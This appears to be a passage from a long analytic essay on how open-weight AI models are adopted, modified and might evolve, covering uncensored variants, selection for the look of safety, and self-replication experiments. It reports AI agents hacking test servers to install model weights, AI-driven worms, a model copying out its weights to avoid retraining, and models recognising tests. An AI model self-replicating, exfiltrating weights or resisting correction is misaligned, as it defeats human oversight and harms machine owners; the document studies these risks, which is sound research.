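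Alibaba's Qwen family is the current leader. By March 2026 it had 942 million downloads in Lambert and Brand's count, almost twice as many as Meta's Llama. Its lead is even larger among new derivatives, where its share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Llama's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. Most new variants therefore start with whatever safety training Alibaba gives Qwen, though these figures don't show how much of it they keep.

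A lead among open models can vanish quickly. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models on many companies' servers, Llama's share of open-model use fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August. A Xiaomi model released in December 2025 reached 27% within about a month. Hugging Face puts average engagement with a model at about six weeks.

Adopters also keep choosing among models after launch. Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. This ratio rose from 1.6 after a week to 9.6 after 90 days for Kimi K2.5, the model behind Ash, while it fell from 4.2 to 0.8 for MiniMax M2.1.

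### What adopters choose by

Capability strongly influences which open models people adopt. Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people pick the best model by default. The best Chinese open models passed the best American ones in users' blind comparisons in December 2024, and Chinese models took the lead in total downloads about eight months later. The timing fits their argument, but Alibaba also released models in more sizes than its rivals, which would have helped adoption regardless of performance.

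Size matters because it largely determines what adopters pay. The weights are free, but an adopter who runs a model at home or in an office pays for hardware and electricity. In *The ATOM Report*, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads. Longpre and colleagues estimate that in 2025 the average downloaded model had 20.8 billion parameters, but the median had only 406 million. Automated tests inflate the download figures for small models, so the typical model that does useful work is probably larger than the median.

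Licences seem to deter few adopters. In Longpre and colleagues' detailed sample, models under open-use licences made up 55% of downloads in 2025, models with no documented licence 31%, and models with an acceptable-use policy, which forbids certain purposes, about 10%. These shares depend on what developers offer as well as on what adopters want, so they can't show that adopters avoid such policies.

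Most adopters never publish their reasons, but researchers who use open models often do. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) tests whether language models can mimic individual survey respondents. It required models that came in versions with and without step-by-step reasoning, ranked near the top of two leaderboards and ran on a single processor. The models also handled German, and the survey's data licence ruled out closed ones. *Leveraging Language Models to Discover Evidence-Based Actions for OSS Sustainability* (2026) based its choice on privacy, type of model, memory requirements and the length of text a model could take in. Neither list includes safety, which is understandable because a model that only sorts or answers text under a researcher's supervision has little opportunity to do harm. Two academic teams are weak evidence about adopters in general.

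### The demand for models that do not refuse

Some adopters prefer models that refuse less often. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), Garcia, May and colleagues at the security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models whose makers had deliberately removed safety training. They found 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies that run more easily on ordinary computers. Together with several hundred merged models, these make up about 0.6% of the roughly two million public models on the site. The share among language models must be higher, because the two million include image, speech and other models.

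Makers published about 89 originals a month until a tool automated the work in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. They mostly start from popular models. Chinese models were the basis for 1% of new releases in early 2024 and for about half from mid-2025, roughly in step with their general success. Removal is often incomplete. Garcia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which such models complied with only 74% of unsafe requests.

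The number of models on offer is a poor guide to how much people use them, so Garcia and colleagues looked at public software on GitHub, where they found 1,643 applications that include or recommend one of these models. General chatbots made up 37%, while cybersecurity tools and document processing made up 16% each. They classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as usable for good or harmful purposes. An AI classifier sorted the applications and nobody checked its results against human judgement, so these proportions are rough.

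*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 models without safeguards, 25 of which had more than a million downloads each. But the most popular, with 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that never had safeguards. People who downloaded it may have wanted a starting point for their own training, so the download figures overstate the demand for models without refusals. Lin and colleagues also examined 188 web applications and found that 52 ran on models without safeguards, which is better evidence of demand. One of these applications reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month.

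Even these adopters care about convenience. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 in late 2025. The rise began before the automated tool increased supply, and it coincided with the growth of Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with one command. One model family powers 30% of the applications, a share that Garcia and colleagues attribute mainly to the family's place in Ollama's catalogue.

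### Who wants safety, and who pays for its absence

Adopters who want safe conduct usually suffer some of the consequences of unsafe conduct. A hospital whose robot attendant injures a patient faces a lawsuit, so it has good reason to prefer a cautious model. If enough adopters had such reasons and could recognise caution, safety dispositions would spread. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a median violation rate of 72.8% for 46 open-weight models and 23.7% for 26 proprietary ones, so a careful hospital might reasonably buy a proprietary model instead. It would then no longer influence which open models spread, and the remaining adopters of open models would, on average, care less about safety.

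Adopters who are indifferent to safety will drop an agent that deletes their files, but may never learn that it misled a stranger. Their choices affect safety only through traits that happen to accompany it, such as speed or ease of installation. Indifference can also preserve a model's dispositions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. If the most capable model refuses some requests, most of these users will leave that behaviour in place.

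Adopters who want models without refusals include fraudsters, who harm their victims, and novelists who want a convincing murder scene and may harm nobody. Demand from both groups keeps unrestricted lineages in circulation, so novelists help keep these models available to fraudsters. Such lineages should persist as a minority, because other adopters have no particular reason to seek them out.

A made-up example shows why people with no preference matter most. Suppose 1,000 people choose between a cautious and an unrestricted version of the same model. A hundred insist on the cautious version, 50 insist on the unrestricted one, and 850 take whichever is easier to install. The cautious version gets 950 adopters if it is easier to install and 100 if the other is. Changing the minds of all 50 people who dislike caution would move the cautious version's share by five percentage points, whereas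 changing which version is easier to install would move it by 85.

### Selecting for the look of safety

Adopters can select only for behaviour they can observe, so those who try hardest to choose safe models might end up with models that are good at appearing safe. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on AI openness and safety, strongly recommends that developers consult safety benchmarks and leaderboards when they choose a model. The more people follow this advice, the more a good score helps a model get adopted, whether or not the model behaves well in use.

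Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulates populations of models, each a bundle of beliefs. Every belief has a signal (how good it makes the model look on a test) and a value (its real effect on the world). Only the signal affects how many offspring a model leaves. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative. The term does not imply an intention to deceive.

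Selection raises the share of deceptive beliefs from 25% to about 35% when signal and value are unrelated, and leaves none when the two match perfectly. Relying more heavily on the same test made almost no difference, with the final share staying between 19% and 21% at every strength of selection Eicher tried. This is to be expected, since a stricter pass mark adds no information about what the test fails to measure.

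Better testing helped, but no single improvement was enough. When the test steadily improved at tracking value, the deceptive share fell by 4.4 percentage points, but so did test scores fall. Updating the questions to target common deceptive beliefs, with no other change, lowered the average real value. Eicher got the best result by combining both measures with mutation, which supplies new beliefs for selection to act on. The deceptive share then fell by 8.7 points, real value rose and test scores held steady. The percentages depend on how Eicher set up the beliefs and do not carry over to real models.

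The objection is therefore sound in principle, but how much it matters depends on how closely a model's behaviour in a trial matches its behaviour in use. The two should be somewhat related, because the same weights produce both. The relationship weakens if a model can recognise a test, and Eicher cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues which found that language models often can. The objection also applies mainly to adopters who want safety, because indifferent adopters do not reward even the appearance of safety.

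### Brennan, Lo and Zhao's model

An adopter's single choice shows little about what happens over many rounds of copying, in which people sometimes reward an agent for finishing a task and sometimes for holding back. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this case mathematically. In each round, all the copies in a lineage face the same situation, such as a request to share a sensitive document. A fraction f of the copies take the task action and send the document, and the rest take the conduct action and withhold it. The environment then rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves m offspring, which inherit f, and the others leave none.

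Suppose the environment rewards the task action in 80% of rounds and the conduct action in 20%. A copy that always takes the task action succeeds 80% of the time. If the copies instead divide 80 to 20, matching the environment, each succeeds 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. The table shows lineages of 100 copies over eight task rounds and two conduct rounds, with m = 2. The order of the rounds makes no difference.

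| Share taking the task action | Success rate of one copy | Growth in a task round | Growth in a conduct round | Size after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | × 1.0 | × 1.0 | 100 |
| 80% | 68% | × 1.6 | × 0.4 | 687 |
| 90% | 74% | × 1.8 | × 0.2 | 441 |
| 100% | 80% | × 2.0 | × 0 | 0 |

The pure task lineage doubles every round until the first conduct round, which on average is the fifth, and then dies out. Yet by the usual measure of fitness, the expected number of copies in the next round, it is the fittest of the four. It leaves 1.6 copies per member on average, against 1.36 for the matching lineage. The expected number is a poor guide here because growth multiplies from round to round, and a single zero wipes out everything before it. Long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the growth factor, where p is the frequency with which the environment rewards the task:

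G(f) = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is largest when p/f = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which means f = p. The loss from any other share is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)). For f = 0.9 the loss is about 0.044 per round, so after 100 rounds a lineage with that share would typically be about 1% of the size of one with f = p.

Matching is a hedge, which is not the same as good conduct, because 80% of the matching lineage's copies break the rule in every conduct round. The best share falls to zero only when humans never reward the task action.

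Brennan and colleagues then ask which kinds of agent could find the right share in each situation. A test environment that rewards only finished tasks favours the pure task policy, which dies out once conduct counts. A second policy gives the task and the rule fixed weights and multiplies each by what is at stake. If the task has any weight, a valuable enough task will outweigh any rule, so an agent that should never share a document will almost certainly share it once the request is urgent enough.

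The third policy learns from experience. If a situation has come up n times and humans rewarded the task k times, the share taking the task action is (a + k)/(a + b + n), where a and b represent the starting assumptions. In a simulation with 144 situations, this policy's loss after 20,000 rounds was 0.005 per round, compared with 0.074 for the best fixed weights.

Later experience can undo what an agent has learned. If a = b = 1 and a lineage has met a situation 100 times, with conduct rewarded every time, it takes another 100 encounters in a test environment that rewards only the task before half its copies break the rule. But an observer who checks one copy per encounter will more likely than not have seen a violation by the twelfth. With ten times as much good experience, it takes ten times as long for half the copies to break the rule, but the observer will still more likely than not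 have seen a violation by about the 37th encounter. If an agent instead gives its latest experience a fixed weight of 10%, half its copies break the rule within seven encounters, however long its earlier training.

A built-in prohibition avoids this erosion, but it can't adapt. If humans reward the forbidden action 5% of the time, a lineage with the prohibition lasts only 20 encounters on average.

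Experiments with small neural networks gave similar results. One network learned to predict which action humans would reward and kept rehearsing its entire history. After 21 encounters per situation in the task-only environment, it broke the rule 12% of the time. Without rehearsal, the same kind of network broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four encounters. Brennan and colleagues do not claim that large language models behave in the same way. If they do, retraining by adopters is a concern, because adopters often lack the original training data to rehearse. By Longpre and colleagues' count, models with publicly available training data made up only about 40% of downloads in 2025.

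The matching result depends on strong assumptions: reward frequencies stay constant, each round is independent of the last, all copies share one outcome, an unrewarded copy leaves no descendants, and the lineage is so large that the share of copies taking each action exactly matches that action's probability. A small lineage is more likely to die out. If five copies each take the task action with a probability of 80%, all five do so about a third of the time, and the lineage ends if that round rewards conduct.

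Hedging helps only when copies share outcomes. If a different customer judges each copy independently, roughly the same fraction succeeds every round and no single round can destroy the lineage, so always taking the task action is best. The best share of task actions is 0.88 when outcomes are shared in half of the rounds and 0.97 when they are shared in a tenth.

The all-or-nothing rule matters just as much. If copies that take the task action in a conduct round still leave 10% of the usual offspring, the best share for the task action rises from 80% to 88.9%. If they leave 20% or more, it rises to 100%. Leniency towards refusal lowers the best share. If copies that decline a rewarded task still leave half the usual offspring, never taking the task action is best as long as humans reward it no more than half the time.

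Brennan and colleagues also assume that the environment observes conduct accurately, so their results do not cover agents that game their evaluators. Their agents cannot ask for clarification either, though that would often be the sensible response to a doubtful request.

Open-weight models mostly fall outside the conditions that favour hedging. The hospital, the novelist and the fraudster each judge their own copy, and a failure in one place seldom makes everyone else drop the model. It would take something like a new law, a platform-wide ban or a widely reported disaster to affect all the copies together. Even then, many would survive on private disks and other sites. More than half of the repackaged models that Garcia and colleagues counted came from three accounts. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models still circulate. With the 80 to 20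 rewards in the example, a ban that misses one offending copy in five is already too weak to favour any caution.

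## What happens when agents copy themselves

Adopters stop copying a model when they lose interest in it, but an agent capable of autonomous replication could continue, because it can set up working copies of itself without a person making or approving them. Researchers have tested this ability since at least 2023, and success rates have risen fast. Whether natural selection would follow also depends on who decided to copy, what the agent copied, and whether the copies differed in ways that their own copies would inherit.

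### Early tests

In December 2024 a team at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models could copy themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1-70B succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-72B in 90%, according to *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, a blogger's notes on the paper of that name. The agents copied both weights and scaffold, and changed their approach when they hit errors. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a critique of the claim, accepts this but points out that the system fell short of the threshold for autonomous replication used by METR, which evaluates AI models.

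The Fudan team followed up in 2025 with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, which succeeded in copying itself 70% of the time. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) notes that this agent had direct access to the machine it was copying itself to. The Fudan researchers had decided that the agent should copy itself and had provided the machine.

In the same year, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, which tests four abilities that an agent would need to replicate in the wild: obtaining its own weights, deploying itself on new systems, acquiring money or computing power, and staying in place for long periods. The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 families. None of the five models tested posed a credible threat at the time, although they succeeded on many components. Because each task is scored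 separately, the results give little evidence of whether a model could complete a whole replication. An agent that usually manages each of ten steps may rarely manage all ten in a row.

### Palisade Research's experiments

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the steps together. They used a single prompt to instruct an agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable test server and install a working model there, along with the scaffold. Nobody intervened after that. A run succeeded if the installed model answered requests.

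The headline success rates exclude runs in which the model refused, which is reasonable for measuring ability. Predictions of spread have to include those runs, because an agent that refuses makes no copies of itself.

| Model that did the copying | Weights it installed | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Copies per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 7.3 |
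| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 14.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 72.5 |

In runs without refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time and GPT-5.4 33%, a ratio of about two and a half to one. Across all runs, the ratio is five to one, so willingness made as much difference between these two models as skill did. Skill is changing quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded 6% of the time, and Opus 4.6 came out nine months later.

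Air and colleagues then tested whether copies could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of non-refusing runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The targets differed from step to step, so the decline doesn't show that the copies were getting worse. The model refused in 62% of runs at the first step, none of the 114 runs at the second and 78% at the third. Its weights were the same throughout, so these differences must have come from the prompts or the circumstances of each step. A change in behaviour between generations therefore doesn't prove that anything heritable has changed.

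In another test, the researchers prompted Qwen3.6-27B once, on a machine in Canada. It spread to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, before the researchers stopped it. On each new machine, the agent installed its weights and scaffold, forwarded the original prompt and started the new copy. The prompt was tiny compared with the tens of gigabytes of weights, but it contained the instruction to continue. Without it, a new copy would have done nothing until someone prompted it.

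The copies varied slightly. Agents put files in different folders, wrote different startup scripts and used different configuration formats. The next copy could inherit some of these differences, since each generation started from whatever the previous one had left on the machine. Nobody measured whether any of the differences affected later success, and no variants competed with each other.

The test servers each had one simple weakness and no further defences, and the prompt named the target. A target also needed suitable graphics processors and, for the largest Qwen model, room for about 119 gigabytes of weights. Air and colleagues expect finding such machines to be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

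### Whether agents copy without being told

Palisade measured whether agents could copy themselves once researchers had decided that they should. There is less evidence about whether agents copy themselves unprompted. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computer cluster. They also cite work by Greenblatt and colleagues on Claude 3 Opus. After it was trained further on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, the model tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

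Both results come from situations that researchers built to provoke the behaviour. Air and colleagues report that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even as measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts said that criminals using such agents are a bigger concern than agents acting alone. That is plausible for the near term, but a criminal has to launch such an agent only once. If the copies then spread unsupervised, the criminal soon has no more influence over which ones survive than an owner who has stopped watching.

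### Closed models that installed another model's weights

Claude and GPT are closed models, so their agents have no access to their own weights. Palisade's researchers therefore chose Qwen3.5-122B-A10B for them, placed its weights on the starting machine with a scaffold and configuration files, and told the closed models to install these. Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen far more reliably than Qwen installed itself.

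Self-replication is an odd name for this result, because Opus 4.6 installed a different company's model, Qwen, on the new machine. GPT-5.4 installed the same Qwen model. The process lacks the heredity that Lewontin's standard requires, since a successful installer's offspring are no better at installing than any other installer's.

The parent's advantage would vanish quickly. A hundred runs by Opus produce about 73 working copies of Qwen. If each copy then makes one attempt and succeeds at the rate Qwen achieved in the first step, refusals included, the next generation has about five. A hundred runs by GPT-5.4 produce about 15 copies in the first generation and one in the second. Opus's lineage starts larger, but both shrink by the same factor from the second generation on. Palisade's public simulator does not account for this decline. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate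 themselves* reports that Opus generated 13,000 replicas within twelve hours in the simulation, which assumes an unlimited supply of targets. The replicas double about every 53 minutes in that scenario, which requires each to be as capable as Opus. Palisade calls the figure an upper limit.

Dispositions don't carry over either. Opus refused in 10% of runs and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 62%, so in this test the child would often have been more reluctant than the parent. The child could just as easily be less reluctant, if a careful parent installed a model whose safety training somebody had removed. In either case, the parent's safety training affects whether a copy is made, and the installed weights affect what the copy does next.

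The Qwen weights did replicate, through the work of an agent that shares nothing with them. In a smaller fraction of runs the agents, most often Opus 4.6, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the starting machine, though nobody had suggested this. The choice affects inheritance, because an agent that copies from its own machine passes on any local changes to the weights, while one that downloads the published version discards them. A lineage that always downloads is reset every generation to whatever the developer released.

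An agent could also copy only the text that defines its character, not the model weights, and keep renting a commercial model. *Personality self-replicators* discusses this case.

### Small devices and a worm

Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, asked whether agents could run without expensive processors. At Anthropic, where both work, researchers linked 15 Android TV boxes, which cost roughly $55 apiece, and used the resulting network to run a single model with 26 billion parameters. It produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, so a 500-token answer would take about 21 minutes. In a separate test, a 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

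*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes a test of the complete self-replication cycle on eight emulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that no other open-weight model in the tests completed the cycle. The devices were unprotected, and Anthropic treats the result as an upper bound on success in the real world.

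No TV box could hold a model as large as GLM-5.2. As Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) points out, GLM-5.2 worked from a server elsewhere, and the model it put on the devices was a small version of Llama. Palisade's case was similar, except that the parent here was an open model. The Llama model hadn't shown it could repeat the process, so disconnecting the server would probably have ended the spread. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. A small model could then install copies of itself. Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to be slow, taking days to double in number, and hard to shut down because it would have no central point.

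A team led from the University of Toronto has built something closer to a self-sustaining population. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, released in an isolated network of 33 machines. In 15 week-long runs, the worm copied itself to 20.4 machines on average and reached up to seven generations. Copies on machines with a suitable graphics processor included the open-weight model and could reason independently. Copies on weaker machines included only the surrounding program and sent their questions to a stronger machine. A count of infected machines therefore overstates the number of complete offspring, and removing one stronger machine can disable several copies that depend on its processor.

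### Why copying is not yet evolution

These experiments measure how well an agent reproduces when someone tells it to. Lewontin's conditions also include heritable differences in reproduction, and selection is blind only where people don't choose which agents reproduce. Palisade tested one model at a time, and its researchers decided when each run ended.

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested what happens when the missing conditions are present. Hintze argues that an exact copy of a weights file can't evolve because all its descendants are identical. He therefore built very small language models, with between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters, that reproduce by writing out a text. The text is a program that, when run, builds a new model and trains it to write out the same text. The models' occasional writing errors are the mutations. The experiment ran in a sandbox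 without network access.

The first version copied itself perfectly in 14 or 15 of every 20 attempts, and every error was fatal. Hintze then made a deliberately poor copier, whose offspring were exact only 5.5% of the time, and let its settings vary somewhat. In each generation, a hundred of these models received equal amounts of computation, using part of it for training and the rest to produce offspring. The next hundred were drawn at random from those offspring. Hintze set the rules of the environment, but selection within it was blind, as nobody scored the models. After 16 generations, 92% of copies were exact, and all 88 working models carried the same two mutations.

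Such a process can also stop itself. In other experiments, models copied their own weights directly and changed a few at random. Most changes were harmful, and many populations died out. In 12 of the 100 populations with the highest mutation rate, a small error disabled the instruction that made the changes. Those lineages took over because none of their offspring were defective, and then stopped evolving. This was possible because computer files can be copied with no mutations at all, which never happens across an animal lineage.

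Hintze also used the output of a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, to train a new one. After about two days on a high-end processor, the child had recovered roughly a third of its parent's advantage over chance on a set of benchmarks. Retraining offspring from scratch takes so much computation that large models are unlikely to evolve this way.

Exact copying can still carry evolutionary risk. Hintze's point holds for a single lineage with no variants in it, but the open-weight ecosystem already contains thousands of variants, including models whose refusals people have deliberately removed. If several of these variants began copying themselves exactly, no new traits would appear, but selection would act on the variation people had already introduced, and the better copiers would crowd out the rest.

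### Breeding on a blockchain

Spore.fun, an experiment that began on the Solana blockchain in December 2024, has agents breed in public. Each agent issues its own cryptocurrency token and runs on secure hardware meant to keep people from interfering. If the token succeeds on the market, the agent earns the right and the money to create a child. The child inherits its parent's traits with some random changes, mainly through the description of its character rather than through retrained weights. An agent that can't support itself is supposed to shut down.

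The price of a token therefore triggers breeding, and no person has to approve a particular birth. But a token gains value only if people buy it, either directly or through trading programs. If those buyers wanted something else from an agent, different agents would breed. The buyers are selectors by the test used earlier, so Spore.fun is closer to a breeder scenario than claims of its autonomy suggest.

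Token buyers are unusual breeders, however. A farmer breeds from the best milkers to get more milk, but a speculator may never use the agent and needs only to believe that someone else will pay more for its token later. This rewards agents for attracting attention. Buyers would care little about an agent's caution unless a scandal could sink the token's price. The agents' independence is also limited by what buyers will spend, because the copying stops without new money.

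### What self-copying would favour

If agents did copy themselves and people stopped choosing among them, selection would act most strongly on willingness to copy. An agent that can replicate but declines leaves no offspring this way. The refusals Palisade recorded show that models already differ in willingness, though the erratic refusal rates for a single set of weights suggest that much of the difference comes from the prompt.

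The resources an agent needs to run would matter next, since an agent that needs fewer can run on more machines and has more left for copying. One of Hintze's lineages cut the computation needed for a copy more than 20,000-fold, losing a major component of its network in the process. But such savings help only if the agent can still reproduce. When Hintze selected parents for speed alone, a mutant that barely trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 places as parent. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population was extinct a generation later.

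Persistence matters because it gives an agent more time to copy itself. An agent that makes one copy every ten days on average will leave half a copy if it lasts five days and three if it lasts thirty. An agent would last longer if it resisted removal, or if it were cheap to run, unobtrusive and useful enough that its owner left it alone.

These pressures would affect some safety dispositions more than others. Selection would work against staying within authorised limits, which rules out unauthorised copying, and against accepting correction, which includes accepting a shutdown. Refusing to help a stranger commit fraud has little to do with copying or survival, and might save some computation. Hintze's results suggest what happens to traits that don't affect reproduction. One lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on its reproduction. After 300 rounds of imperfect copying, 26 had mutated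 and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly. Exact copying of the weights would have preserved all 100 facts. A refusal that neither helps nor hinders copying could therefore last indefinitely in a lineage that copies its weights exactly, but slowly decay in one that copies imperfectly.

### One willing agent among a hundred

Suppose that 99 of 100 agents decline to copy themselves, while the other agent and its copies double in number every day. After ten days there are 1,024 copying agents, and the 99 that decline make up about 9% of the population. Those 99 have kept their dispositions and their jobs, but the average disposition of the population has changed.

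The example assumes that each copy is as likely as its parent to attempt copying and as able to succeed. If half of the new copies lack the instruction to continue, the number of copying agents grows by 50% a day instead of 100%. After ten days there are about 58 copying agents and 57 inert copies, and the original 99 are still 46% of the total. In Palisade's closed-model case the problem is worse, because the child has a different model's abilities.

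Doubling daily is also demanding, because an agent with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's success rate, counting refusals as failures, would need about 14 attempts a day even against Palisade's weak targets. The table varies one assumption at a time and gives the share of agents that decline to copy.

| Assumption | Copying agents after 10 days | Decliners' share after 10 days | Decliners' share after 30 days |
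|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 1,024 | 9% | Practically 0% |
| Room for only 500 agents | 401 | 20% | 20% |
| Defenders remove 40% of copying agents daily | 6 | 94% | 29% |
| Defenders remove 60% of copying agents daily | Fewer than 1 on average | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| An agent can afford a copy only every four days | 4 | 96% | 44% |

A shortage of machines protects agents that decline to copy themselves only while they keep the machines they already have. If owners retire a tenth of the remaining decliners each day and copying agents take over the vacant machines, 35 of the 99 decliners remain after ten days and about four after thirty.

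If the copying agents double daily, defenders must remove more than half of them each day to reduce their number. Removal also has to be selective. If defenders switch off 40% of all agents indiscriminately, both groups become smaller, but the decliners' share after ten days is still 9%.

Costs slow copying but don't necessarily stop it. Air and colleagues put the rent for a processor that can run the smaller Qwen models at $1 to $2 an hour, so 1,024 paying copies would need roughly $25,000 to $49,000 a day. An agent that earns less than its rent dies out, while one with a small surplus takes longer to double its number of copies. Agents on stolen machines escape this limit because the owners pay. Guan and colleagues put the attacker's marginal cost for each new infection at zero. How fast such agents spread depends on the supply of vulnerable machines and how quickly the agents are removed.

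People also keep installing new agents while existing ones copy themselves. If they install 100 agents a day that decline to copy themselves, and nothing limits the copying agents, the decliners make up 52% of the population after ten days, but the copying agents keep doubling and soon outnumber them. If defenders also remove 40% of the copying agents each day, the decliners still make up 93% after thirty days.

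## Model weights as the inherited unit

The projections for self-copying agents assumed that each copy has its parent's dispositions. That assumption is safest for copies of a weights file, which a computer can duplicate exactly. The hope that training an open-weight model to be careful makes all its descendants careful rests on the same assumption. It holds for unmodified copies, but many people alter the weights before passing them on.

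### The case for weights

A downloaded file either matches the original exactly or is corrupt, and anyone can check which by comparing checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents. Unmodified copies therefore inherit their traits more faithfully than any animal or plant does, and the transmission term of the Price equation is zero for them.

Weights also store most of what a model learns in training. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns language and facts from a very large amount of text. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Both stages change the same weights, so a copy of them includes both the knowledge from pretraining and the tendency to refuse some instructions.

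Lineages of weights are also fairly easy to trace. Longpre and colleagues count a model as derived if it adapts another model's weights, but not if it only shares the other's architecture or code. This definition is narrower than the everyday notion of a model family, which matters when interpreting safety results. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of refusals, found that behaviour varies less within families than between them. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, the rate of unsafe output stayed below 0.12% from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, while needless refusals rose only from 6.62% to 8.61%. But Meta trained Llama 3.1 from scratch, not from Llama 2's weights. The similarity probably comes from Meta's training methods, so it is weak evidence for inheritance through weights.

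### How people change weights

| Change | What people do | What the new model inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train a model further on new examples | One parent's weights, slightly altered |
| Adapter | Train a small add-on and leave the original weights alone | One parent's weights exactly, plus the add-on |
| Merging | Combine the weights of two or more models | A share of each parent's weights |
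| Quantisation | Store each weight with less precision | One parent's weights, rounded |
| Distillation | Train a model on another model's outputs | Some of the teacher's behaviour, but none of its weights |

Fine-tuning resembles reproduction with mutation, except that the person training the model has a purpose. Someone who trains a model on legal contracts wants it to be better at contracts, and any effect on its refusals is usually unintended.

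Most adapters use a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). If W₀ is one of the model's tables of weights, with d rows and d columns, the adapted table is

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and α sets the strength of the change. The rank r is small, so the adapter is small too. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, B and A together have 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W₀. People can share the adapter as a separate file and attach it to any copy of the same base model.

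The simplest way to merge two models is to average their corresponding weights. Suppose post-training shifted one parent's weights towards refusing, but not the other's. Their child has half the shift, and merging that child with an unrestricted model leaves a quarter. If both parents have the same shift, the child inherits all of it. Biologists call this blending inheritance. It troubled Darwin because a rare useful variation would be diluted away within a few generations. Refusals may not fall in proportion to the shift, since a model may keep refusing until the shift falls below some threshold and then stop abruptly.

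Quantisation rounds a model's weights to make it small enough for ordinary computers. The rounding can change the model's behaviour, but people seldom build on quantised copies, so these changes rarely accumulate. In Dawkins's terms, most quantised models are close to dead-end replicators, even though they may account for much of model use in practice.

Treating weights as the inherited unit works least well for distillation. A student model can closely resemble its teacher without inheriting any of the teacher's weights, and under Longpre and colleagues' definition the two aren't parent and child.

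### Family trees on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the largest study of these lineages. It covers the metadata of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and about 1.25 million model cards, the documents that describe a model. Uploaders can name a model's parent in a tag, and the study uses these tags to build family trees. One of IBM's Granite 3.1 models, for example, has 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of its 18 children, 5 were fine-tuned and 13 quantised, and only two of the fine-tuned ones had children of their own. Some lineages on the site run to nearly 40 generations, but many trees are broad and shallow, with most models close to the base.

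To measure resemblance, Laufer and colleagues treated each model's metadata, such as its task, licence, languages and software library, as its DNA. They counted the terms in each model's metadata, gave rare terms more weight, and computed a similarity score that is 1 for models with the same terms in the same proportions and 0 for models with no terms in common. They compared only models linked by fine-tuning, because merged models have several parents and because quantised models and adapters rarely have offspring.

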